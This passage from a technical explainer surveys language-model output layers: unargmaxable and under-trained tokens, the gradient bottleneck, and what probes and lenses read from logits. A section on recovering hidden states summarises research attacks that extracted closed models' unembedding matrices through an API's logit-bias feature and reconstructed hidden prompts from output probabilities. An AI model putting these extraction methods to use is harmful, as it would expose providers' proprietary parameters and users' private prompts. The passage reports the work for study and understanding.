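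A bias can make an interior token argmaxable. If "Canberra" had a bias of 0.1 and the other cities had none, it would rank first when the hidden state is near zero, where all the inner products are small. But this would happen only for hidden states shorter than about 0.27, and a model might never produce one that short. The range of possible hidden states therefore matters when there is a bias. Without one, doubling h doubles every logit and keeps the ranking. Grivas and colleagues assumed that every number in h lies between −100 and 100. When they checked this for two translation models on 10 million sentence pairs each, the most extreme values were −95.4 and 94.4.

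### Which models have unargmaxable tokens?

Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models. Six were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, and the seventh was GPT-2, which generates text from left to right. The quick search needed less than 1.2 steps per token on average. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and also found none.

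Of the 143 translation models that Grivas and colleagues tested, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, all from one group:

| Developer | Models tested | Models with unargmaxable tokens | Width | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 32 | 13 | 512 | yes |
| Edinburgh | 82 | 0 | 500 or 512 | yes |
| Bergamot | 25 | 0 | 256 to 1,024 | yes |
| FAIR (Facebook) | 4 | 0 | 1,024 | no |

Each affected model had between 1 and 184 such tokens. Most were single characters, and many others were noise, such as strings of accented letters. Only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti" in the Bulgarian-English model and most of the Russian word for "preliminary" in the English-Russian one. The search left out tokens with digits or punctuation.

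Some of these tokens are unargmaxable only because of the assumed range, −100 to 100. The Arabic-English model had the most, 184, but the quick search had found a winning hidden state for all but 40 of its tokens. So at least 144 of the 184 can rank first, but only with a hidden state outside that range.

An unargmaxable token can still appear in a translation. Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step, so a token that ranks second can be kept. Grivas and colleagues tested only whether a token can rank first and left beam search for future work.

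### Why width helps

Grivas and colleagues also filled output matrices with random numbers between −1 and 1, for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond a width of about 30. As in the earlier example at width 4,096, a hidden state equal to a token's own row gives that token a high logit, about √d standard deviations above the average of the others. At width 30 that is 5.5 standard deviations, and for a row of typical length, the chance that any of the other 9,999 tokens scores higher is about 1 in 5,000. Even if one does, a different hidden state may still rank the token first.

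Trained rows are not random, though, and the Helsinki models had unargmaxable tokens at width 512. Width also doesn't predict how easily the quick search succeeds. Bergamot's small "student" models, which learn from the outputs of larger "teacher" models, were easier to check than the teachers, although the teachers were up to four times as wide. Results also varied with the random starting values. In three Edinburgh models that differed only in those values, the quick search failed for 8, 3 and 366 tokens. The linear programme then showed that all of these tokens were argmaxable.

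### Newer models

There appears to be no published exact test of a language model released in 2024 or later. Such a test would not require access to W. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that researchers can identify a model's unargmaxable tokens from the set of logit vectors it can produce, and that they can recover this set through a commercial interface.

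Meyer and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on newer models. They estimated the range of each number in the final hidden state, sampled 50 million points uniformly from the box defined by those ranges, and recorded which token ranked first at each point. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, a single token ranked first at 81% of the points. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, no token ranked first at more than about 0.01% of them. In most of the models they tested, the vast majority of tokens ranked first only in tiny parts of the box.

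A token that ranks first at any point in such a sample is argmaxable, but one that never does may be argmaxable too, because the region where it ranks first may be too small for random points to hit. A trained model's hidden states aren't random, so the model may reliably reach even a tiny region when the token fits the text.

### Under-trained tokens

Models also fail to produce some tokens because they had too little training on them, regardless of the geometry of W. Developers often build a tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. They are also commonly called "glitch tokens" because they can cause strange outputs when they appear in a prompt. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", and many others are usernames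 or fragments of them.

In each training step, the row of the correct next token moves towards the current hidden state, and all other rows move away from it in proportion to their probabilities. The row of a token that is never correct only moves away. Land and Bartolo note that such rows therefore end up pointing in a similar direction, which lets the model give them very negative logits. They looked for under-trained tokens by measuring how close each row was to the average row of known unused tokens. For models with separate input and output matrices, they instead looked for unusually short rows in the input matrix. They then prompted the model with repetitive text that would normally make each candidate likely, and counted the candidate as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

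Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary met this criterion. The rate depends on training as well as on the vocabulary. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although they share the same 256,000-token vocabulary. Two larger versions of GPT-2 had 49 and 67, while Grivas and colleagues found that every token in the smallest version was argmaxable. The GPT-2 models differ in size, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a token can be practically impossible to elicit even when some hidden state would rank it first.

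In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Using greedy decoding, they asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one task for 14.9% of tokens, but a model can miscount the letters of a word that it can write correctly. The share of tokens that a model failed to repeat exactly ranged from 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B to 9.6% for Mistral-7B.

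Even these failures may come from misreading the token in the prompt. In one case, a model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, but correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome". Tang and colleagues replaced problematic tokens in the input with several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. On average, 82% of the tokens that had failed repetition then passed. The model itself was unchanged, so in those cases the output layer had not kept it from writing the string. Between 0.8% and 2.1% of each vocabulary still failed. A pass does not prove that the original token can rank first, because the model may have written the string with other tokens.

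Neither kind of token is likely to explain why a model fails to state a fact it has learned. To learn a fact from text, a model has to see text that states it, so each token of the answer is the correct next token at least a few times. Most unargmaxable and under-trained tokens rarely or never appear in training text. An obscure name could still include such a token, but the model may be able to spell the name with other tokens.

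## Does the output layer make some answers harder to learn?

The output layer can also interfere with training, which Godey and Artzi consider a more serious problem than the rank limit. At each position in a training text, the model's error consists of V numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, but only d numbers reach the layers below. Their experiments show that a narrow output layer slows training. But in the one experiment that isolates the compression of the error, that compression accounts for only part of the effect.

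### From the error to the hidden state

In training, a model predicts the next token of a text and then adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is minus the logarithm of that token's probability. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each number it depends on, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. For the logits, the gradient g is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. Multiplying g by the transpose of the output matrix gives the gradient for the hidden state:

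gradient for h = Wᵀg

Suppose the toy model that ranked "Seattle" above "Olymp" now trains on a text in which "Olymp" comes next. Wᵀg is then about (−0.14, 0.54). Subtracting it from the hidden state, (1.4, 0.2), gives (1.54, −0.34), and "Olymp" moves into first place:

| Token | Probability before | Gradient for the logit | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.49 | 0.49 | +0.28 | 0.37 |
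| Olymp | 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.82 | 0.52 |
| ia | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.76 | 0.00 |
| Tacoma | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.68 | 0.11 |

The step also raises the logit of "Tacoma", although lowering it would reduce the loss. That logit always equals the logit of "Olymp" minus half that of "Seattle", so raising "Olymp" by 0.60 and lowering "Seattle" by 0.49 would raise "Tacoma" by about 0.85. Therefore, no change in the hidden state can move all four logits the way g indicates.

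Changes in h can move the logits only within the plane spanned by the two columns of W. Multiplying by Wᵀ removes the part of g that is perpendicular to this plane, which here has 97% of the length of g. The part within the plane has 22% of the length. (By Pythagoras, the squares of the two shares add up to one, so a 97% loss doesn't leave only 3%.)

Godey and Artzi measured the same loss of gradient in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, using 10,000 web documents. The removed part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's length, and the remaining part, which is perpendicular to it, had roughly 10% to 30%. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the removed share hardly changed during training.

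Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, confirm that trained output layers lose about as much of the gradient as random matrices of the same shape. With 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a random matrix would keep about √(4,096/128,000), or 18%, of the length of a typical vector. A better choice of directions could keep more, since fewer than 1,000 directions capture 70% of the gradient for a batch of text in Pythia-1B.

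As with "Tacoma", the remaining signal raises related tokens as well as the correct one. Godey and Artzi examined how GPT-2 models would learn from a sentence giving John Wayne's birth date as May 26th, 1907. The signal for "1907" also raised nearby years and some unrelated tokens, such as "metry". The signal for "Wayne" also raised "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit", which occur near "Wayne" in other contexts. The correct token was always raised the most.

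### Does the removed part matter?

Wᵀg is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state h, so no small step in h reduces the loss faster than a step of the same length along −Wᵀg. The removed part contains only logit changes that no change in h could produce while W stays fixed. Losing 97% of the length therefore doesn't mean losing 97% of what the layers could have learned. In the toy model, one step corrected the answer.

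Training also uses the removed part to update W. The gradient for W, g hᵀ, contains all V components of the error. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) left the perpendicular part out of these updates in a small model that predicts text byte by byte. The loss on new text rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than from any other change tested on that model.

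Godey and Artzi's argument depends on considering many contexts together. They put the errors into a matrix with one row per context and prove that, under mild conditions, its rank is close to V. A single training step can change the matrix of logits by a matrix of rank at most 2d, with d from the hidden states and d from W, so no step can follow the ideal direction exactly. They also found that, for the same total change in the logits, changing them directly along the gradient reduced the loss by orders of magnitude more than changing them through the hidden states.

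But that ideal treats every logit in every context as a separate adjustable number. Nearly every context in a batch of web text is unique, as Godey and Artzi show, so a model with that freedom could fit its training text without learning anything about new text. Sharing d numbers among V tokens helps a model generalise. To find out whether the compression is harmful, we need experiments that change the output layer and measure how well the model learns.

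### Narrower output layers

Godey and Artzi trained eight models that had the same six layers of width 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters, but different output layers. They built W as the product of two smaller matrices, A and B, which limited its rank to a chosen value between 32 and 4,096. Each model had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows the final average accuracy on six question sets and perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

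| Rank of W | Average accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 406.6 |
| 64 | 45.2% | 129.7 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1% | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32, so it learned about 16 times faster. This is better evidence of harm than the lost length of the gradient, because it measures what the models learned. However, no current large model has a width close to 32, and most of the improvement comes below rank 1,024. If the ratio of vocabulary to width matters more than width, the lower ranks are more relevant. Gemma 4 E4B has 102 vocabulary tokens per dimension, the same ratio as a rank of about 480 in this experiment.

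The Hugging Face download page for the eight *Gradient Bottleneck* models attributes the differences between them to the compressed gradient alone. The experiment does not support this, because a low-rank W also restricts the logits a model can produce.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, had already shown that this restriction hurts performance by itself. They froze the layers of several trained models and trained only new output layers of limited rank. Performance fell noticeably at ranks below about 1,000, and this drop could not have come from changes to the other layers, since they were frozen.

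Their main aim was to explain why some small models get worse late in training. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training. One direction came to dominate the output matrices of small Pythia models around the time the models got worse. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show which change caused the other. Pythia-160M has a width of 768, well below that of the current models listed earlier.

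Murugan separated the two effects of a low-rank output layer. One set of models computed ordinary logits and updated W as usual, but the gradient reaching the hidden state had limited rank. In another set, W itself had limited rank, which restricted both the logits and the gradient. The larger model had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a width of 96 and 2.3 million parameters. At rank 48, limiting only the gradient raised its loss by 0.059, about a third of the 0.180 increase from limiting W.

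That share was larger when the restriction was more severe. In the byte-level model, which has a width of 32, the gradient restriction alone did 44% as much damage as a low-rank W at rank 16, and 69% as much at rank 4. The gradient restriction may therefore account for much of the slowness of Godey and Artzi's slowest models, whose output rank was less than a thirtieth of their width. But Murugan's models are about a thousand times smaller, so the proportions may not carry over. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gradient hinders learning in an ordinary full-rank model, because it removed gradient directions that such a model's hidden state receives.

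### A language of repetitions

In the artificial language SpamLang, each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a model only has to copy the previous token. Restricted logits don't seem to prevent this, because a width of two is enough to rank any token first, as explained earlier. Godey and Artzi trained transformers of width 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The model with 16,384 symbols kept repeating the symbol it started with, but the one with 131,072 soon switched to other symbols, and no learning rate they tried made it converge properly.

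A larger vocabulary also leaves fewer examples of each symbol. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol occurs about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary. But each sequence contains 64 copies of one symbol, so Murugan calculates that the model trains on only about five sequences per symbol. With 1,024 symbols, it trains on more than 600 per symbol.

To test whether this matters, Murugan trained a much simpler model to map each symbol to another fixed symbol. It reached 100% accuracy with 128 one-token sequences per symbol, but 26.6% with two 64-token sequences per symbol, which contain the same number of tokens. A transformer can use earlier positions in a sequence, so it may learn more from repeated tokens than this model did. Even so, scarce examples could explain at least part of the failure on SpamLang.

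Murugan also enlarged the byte-level model's vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 by adding tokens that never occurred in the text, and the loss barely changed. This is a weak test of a natural vocabulary, because tokens that are never correct soon get very low probabilities and add little to the error.

### New output layers

Godey and Artzi tried several repairs that kept the ordinary output layer, such as pushing the columns of W to be perpendicular, but all of them slowed training. Mixtures of softmaxes and other functions of a single hidden state don't remove the limit either, because the gradient still passes through d numbers.

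In their later paper, Godey and Artzi add a second output layer that can copy tokens from earlier in the text. It gives each earlier position a weight, and the copying probability of a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs. The model then mixes the two distributions:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P_output(token) + λ × P_copy(token)

The model learns to set λ at each position. The copying layer compares earlier positions instead of the whole vocabulary, so it compresses the gradient less. Early in a text, the gradient keeps up to 85% of its length.

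The trained models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, models with full attention, which can look at all the preceding text, reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 times faster. Models that could look at only the last 256 tokens reached their counterparts' final loss twice as fast. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Predictions improved even where the model gave copying almost no probability, which suggests that the shared layers had learned more.

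Two more experiments support the idea that the gradient plays a role. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying layer's gradient from reaching the other layers, the model kept only about a quarter of its improvement. In models that predict single bytes, whose vocabulary (257) is smaller than their width (576), the copying layer brought no improvement.

Each result also has another possible explanation. Without the gradient, the layers can't learn to produce hidden states that help the copying layer find the right position, and the model did copy much less. Bytes may be easy to predict without a copying layer. The copying models also learned SpamLang with up to 512,000 symbols, while the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy at that size. But a copying layer can repeat a symbol that the model has hardly ever seen, so it would help whether the ordinary model's low accuracy came from the compressed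 gradient or from a lack of examples.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) removes the separate row for each token. In its main version, each token has a unique code of four numbers between 0 and 16,383, which the model predicts one after another. With a vocabulary of 32,000, about two tokens share each number in each position of the code, so a rare token can benefit from training on a more common one.

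At 1 billion parameters, this design beat an ordinary model on nine of ten tests and raised LAMBADA accuracy from 30.4% to 35.3%. At 3 billion, it did better on all ten, scoring 37.3% on LAMBADA against the ordinary model's 28.6%. But the ordinary model scored lower on LAMBADA at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion, so part of the larger gain may reflect a weak baseline. Xue and colleagues ran each configuration only once. At 100 million parameters, an ordinary model with four extra layers did better than this design on seven of the ten tests.

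Xue and colleagues also compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of rare words with human ratings. At a billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.26 for their model's final hidden states and 0.22 for an ordinary model with two extra layers. The linear correlation was slightly lower for their model, at 0.20 against 0.22. They credit their gains mainly to the higher rank of the logits, but did not test whether more of the gradient reached the layers.

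### Rare names

If compression makes the error signal less precise, a model should need more examples to tell a rare name or an exact year from related ones, and rare names would be among the last things it learns. After a few mentions of John Wayne's birth, for example, it might assign higher probability to years around 1907 without singling out 1907.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens late, but the smaller number of examples alone could explain this. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the input vector of a token that occurs once in training accumulates at most 1/100,000 as much gradient signal as that of a token that occurs about a million times.

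The training algorithm can also make a model give rare tokens too little probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a small model trained on an artificial language with Adam, a standard algorithm that scales each update by the size of recent gradients. The model gave rare tokens less probability than their frequency in the data when β₂, which sets how long past gradients affect this scaling, was 0.95. With β₂ at 0.999, the effect was too small to measure. Godey and Artzi also used a β₂ of 0.95, so their models may have had this problem at every output rank.

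Learning an answer late would not by itself create a gap between what a probe finds and what the model generates. The compression affects the gradient that trains the layers, while the rows of W receive the full error. If the compression kept the layers from learning that Olympia is the capital of Washington, the hidden state after the question would lack the answer, so a probe on that state would fail too.

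A gap could still arise with probes that read the hidden state after a candidate answer, because a model might learn to recognise a rare name before it learns to produce it. The model can learn to recognise the name by predicting the common words that follow it, but to produce the name it must single out the name's own rare tokens.

No published study appears to have linked the gradient bottleneck to a probe-generation gap, but the eight models with different output ranks could be used to test for a link. After giving each model the same amount of training, researchers could compare the accuracy of probes trained on it with the accuracy of its stated answers. If lower ranks reduced both equally, the narrow output layer would have kept the models from learning the facts. If only the stated answers became less accurate, the models would have learned facts that they could not state. Determining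 whether the compressed gradient or the restricted logits caused that gap would also require Murugan's models in which only the gradient has a lower rank.

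## Does the unembedding discard what a probe can read?

In a typical trained model, the unembedding discards almost nothing from the final hidden state. If a linear probe can read a fact from that state, another linear probe can read it from the logits. The fact may still have little effect on the model's answer, because a probe can combine all the logits with any weights, while greedy decoding depends only on which logit is largest.

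### Recovering the hidden state from the logits

In the toy model with "Seattle" and "Olymp", each logit is a weighted sum of the two numbers in the hidden state, h₁ and h₂. The logit of "Seattle" is 2h₁ and the logit of "Olymp" is 2h₁ − h₂, so we can work backwards:

h₁ = z(Seattle) / 2 and h₂ = z(Seattle) − z(Olymp)

After the question about Washington's capital, the logits are 2.8 for "Seattle" and 2.6 for "Olymp", and together they determine the hidden state, (1.4, 0.2). A probe that computes 3h₁ − 5h₂ from the hidden state therefore gives the same result, 3.2, as one that computes 5z(Olymp) − 3.5z(Seattle) from the logits.

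This works for any model whose unembedding W has full column rank, which means that only a hidden state of zero gives every token a logit of zero. If two hidden states produced the same logits, their difference would produce logits of zero, so the two states must be identical. Let z be the list of all V logits. Then

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

Full column rank guarantees that the inverse exists. Substituting this formula into a linear probe gives

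v · h + b = u · z + b, where u = W(WᵀW)⁻¹v

The right side is a linear probe on the logits, with one weight per token. It gives the same output as the original probe on every hidden state, so it is equally accurate. A nonlinear probe on the logits can also match any nonlinear probe on h, because it can first calculate h from the logits.

The softmax removes only a constant shared by all the logits, so we can still recover their differences by subtracting one log-probability from another:

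log pₛ − log pₜ = (wₛ − wₜ) · h

In the toy model, log P(Olymp) − log P(Tacoma) equals h₁ and log P(Seattle) − log P(Olymp) equals h₂, so three probabilities are enough to recover the hidden state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that d + 1 probabilities generally determine h up to a linear transformation, which anyone who knows W can undo. The exception is a direction in which moving the hidden state raises every logit by the same amount, because this leaves the probabilities unchanged.

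The earlier example of a readout loss, where every row of W had a zero in the third place, breaks the assumption of full column rank. Training is unlikely to produce an exact zero in the same place in all 100,000 rows. A more realistic concern is that some directions have so little weight in W that they hardly affect the logits.

### What normalisation and rounding remove

A probe on the vector r, before the final normalisation, can read things that a probe on h cannot. RMSNorm removes the length of r, and LayerNorm also removes its mean. The learned weights γ can nearly remove individual entries of the vector. In two Qwen3 models, Xu found a few weights close to zero, which left two directions almost unread in the 8-billion-parameter model and three in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Xu also found that, within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, these two or three directions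 accounted for about 40% of the squared distance of hidden states from their average.

A singular value decomposition of W finds d perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. Each has a singular value σ, which is how far the logit vector moves when the hidden state moves one unit in that direction. To recover the hidden state's position along a direction from the logits, we have to divide by σ, so a small σ magnifies any rounding error in the logits. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If moving along a direction changes every logit by much less than that, the position would be hard to recover from logits stored in this format, although combining thousands of logits averages out some of the error.

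Researchers have measured how many directions the unembedding preserves, including in models whose parameters are secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected the logits for many random prompts. A model of width d computes all its logits from d numbers, so once the collection contains d linearly independent examples, the logits for any further prompt are a weighted sum of those examples. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of independent examples stopped growing at about 2,048.

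They then recovered the entire unembeddings of two closed OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20. The interface showed log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but users could move any token into that group by adding a number to its logit. With a similar method, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. The post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* gives roughly even odds that the width is 4,608, a size that would suit the hardware. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), even the order of the tokens can approximately reveal the set of logits a model can produce, if the hidden states follow a normal distribution and the logits vary equally and largely independently.

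If unembeddings discarded many directions, these counts would be well below the models' true widths. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, and in five of them the count was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, with 757 directions out of 768.

To test how much content survives in the probabilities, Nazir and colleagues trained a second language model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from about d numbers per generated token, calculated from those probabilities. The first token of a response usually reveals little about the prompt, but the second model exactly reconstructed 24% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat from that token's probabilities alone. An older method that used all V probabilities for the same token reconstructed 17%. With 64 tokens, the new method reconstructed 51%.

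However, the presence of information doesn't show that a model has learned an answer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that the last-layer hidden states of models such as GPT-2 uniquely determine the input text. Someone who knows geography could then read the question about Washington's capital from the hidden states and answer it, even if the model had never learned the answer. A sufficiently powerful probe could do the same, which is one reason to use linear probes. The formula for u is useful here because it turns every linear probe on h into another linear probe.

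### How a readable fact can leave the answer unchanged

Suppose the toy model's hidden state has a third number, s, which is 5 if "Olympia" is the right answer and −5 if it isn't. The first two numbers are 1.4 and 0.2 in both cases, and we can ignore normalisation. The third column of W is nearly constant, so s moves all the logits by almost the same amount:

| Token | Third number in row of W | Logit at s = 5 | Probability (rounded) | Logit at s = −5 | Probability (rounded) |
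|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1.00 | 7.80 | 0.48 | −2.20 | 0.50 |
| Olymp | 1.01 | 7.65 | 0.41 | −2.45 | 0.39 |
| ia | 1.00 | 4.20 | 0.01 | −5.80 | 0.01 |
| Tacoma | 0.99 | 6.15 | 0.09 | −3.75 | 0.11 |

A probe on the logits could read s perfectly by checking whether the logit of "Seattle" is positive. But "Seattle" ranks first either way, and the probabilities hardly change. "Olymp" would rank first only if s were above 20. We can still calculate s from the exact probabilities, but an error of 0.1 in the log-ratio between "Seattle" and "Olymp" would change the calculated s by almost 7, enough to reverse its sign.

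A fact can also affect only the logits of improbable tokens. Doubling a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raises its log-probability by 0.69, the same amount as doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6. A probe on log-probabilities could detect either change equally well, but the first would have no effect on greedy decoding.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much unused information the logits contain. They showed images of simple objects to three models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere?" They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image, either from hidden states or from the highest logits for the first token.

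In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer's hidden state identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy. A probe on two logits, essentially those of "yes" and "no", reached only 14%, close to the 12% expected by chance, but about 35 logits were enough for 84%. Predicting the number of other objects in the image required more logits. The average error was 0.60 objects with the hidden state, 1.78 with two logits and 0.84 with roughly 500.

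The question sometimes mentioned the colour, which would make the colour easier to find in the logits. The probes were less accurate for properties that the question left out, but could still predict them well. These properties were irrelevant to the yes-or-no question, so a correct answer didn't need to include them. The experiment confirms that a short answer can leave most of the information in the logits unused, but it doesn't show that the logits contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

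### Directions that the unembedding reads weakly

Xu's experiments suggest that most directions with small singular values affect the output, so they are unlikely to hold knowledge that never affects it. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu divided the directions into twenty equal groups by singular value. For each text, Xu replaced the part of the hidden state in the group with the smallest singular values with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the top token in 25% to 48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

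The singular value measures how much the logits vary over the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which is implausible in any given context. The rows of two plausible tokens can differ along a direction in which most rows are alike. Xu found that the weakest 5% of directions accounted for several times 5% of the squared difference between the rows of the top two tokens.

In another test, Xu replaced the most weakly read part of a text's hidden state with the same part from a second text, whose top token was the first text's runner-up. The runner-up then became the top token in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with 22% to 40% for random replacements. A weakly read direction can therefore determine whether the top token is "Seattle" or "Olymp", so a small singular value alone does not prove that a fact has no effect on the output.

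Two earlier studies found that removing the weakest directions had little effect on models' top tokens or task accuracy. When Xu repeated one of these removals on Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after equally large random removals. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the disagreement. In Xu's test, the median text showed little extra loss, and the most affected tenth of texts accounted for most of the total.

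GPT-2 Small has directions that the unembedding barely reads. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the unembedding matrix's singular values drop almost to zero after about the 755th of 768. This closely matches the 757 directions that Carlini and colleagues counted using only the model's outputs. Certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to the directions with near-zero singular values.

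Entropy neurons affect the output by making r longer. Suppose r in the toy model has a third number that every row of W multiplies by zero. With r = (7, 1, 0), "Seattle" has a probability of 0.52 and "Olymp" 0.40. With r = (7, 1, 20), normalisation divides the first two numbers by a larger amount, and the probabilities become 0.37 and 0.34. Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

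To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from several families with up to 7 billion parameters. A probe might therefore read a model's uncertainty from directions that have almost no influence on which answer the model ranks highest.

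Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which can change the ranking of tokens. If these neurons push the output towards common tokens when the model is uncertain, a common name could outrank a rare one that earlier layers favoured.

### Applying the unembedding to earlier layers

Researchers can also apply the unembedding to earlier layers, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. If r_l is the vector after layer l, the lens computes

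z = W · Norm(r_l)

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent information in the same way as the last one, which is often false. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned correction for each layer:

z = W · Norm(A_l r_l + b_l)

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lens in the study of multi-token answers described earlier, also found that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens ranks one of the ten most frequent tokens first in more than 75% of cases. Later layers replace about 80% of those early predictions.

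The logit lens preserves what a linear probe can read from the normalised vector, for the same reason the final unembedding does. But researchers usually look at only its top few tokens, and the information may be in the logits of other tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained a probe on the tuned-lens logits of two tokens, "yes" and "no", collected from every layer. Although neither word names a colour, the probe identified the object's colour with 62% accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 14% from the final layer's two logits alone.

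Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, it can also miss what a middle layer represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens indicates what a model is likely to predict, and that its corrections may obscure the intermediate steps. If a model represents "Olympia" in a middle layer but usually goes on to write "Seattle", the correction may translate that middle state into "Seattle". The lens's list of top tokens may also miss a property such as whether a statement is true, because the property may have no token of its own.

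The tuned lens's correction doesn't always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compared what share of image positions each lens made interpretable in four language models connected to image encoders. The tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens on one model and did worse on the other three.

A layer may also hold information in a form that needs nonlinear processing before it aligns with the right token's row of the unembedding matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) inserts a small neural network before the unembedding and measures how much more often the right token then ranks first. The increase indicates how much the logit lens missed, but the added network might compute part of the answer itself.

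The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, corrects for the way representations change between layers. It does this with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* tested it on a model with 0.8 billion parameters and a French sentence about the season after summer. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens ranked the concepts "season" and "summer" at about 1 or 2, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower.

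*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens but says it reveals little about how a model computes the concepts that the method finds. The method's reliability on other models is uncertain, since *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result.

Other methods, such as the model that Nazir and colleagues trained to reconstruct prompts, can produce whole sentences. Such a decoder has learned patterns of language and can fill gaps with plausible text, so researchers need a way to check its output. Nazir and colleagues could compare each reconstruction with the real prompt, but no such reference text exists for something a model represents but doesn't state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* uses gradients, rather than a trained decoder, to search for the input that produced the given hidden states, so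 its method can recover only that input, not anything the model inferred from it.

### Answers that fade in the last layers

Suppose the toy model's second-to-last layer leaves r = (7, −1), for which W ranks "Olymp" first, as we saw earlier. The last layer then adds (0, 2), which produces the original r = (7, 1), and W ranks "Seattle" first. W is the same in both cases, so the unembedding can rank the right answer first. The last layer caused the mistake by changing the state that W multiplies.

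Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar pattern for counting letters. They gave models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and recorded the next token. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes on the last token of the word gave the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model.

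Some of that information did not reach the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate there than at the earlier position, and their accuracy stayed below 80%. The unembedding reads only the final position, so it could not have used any information that remained at the earlier one.

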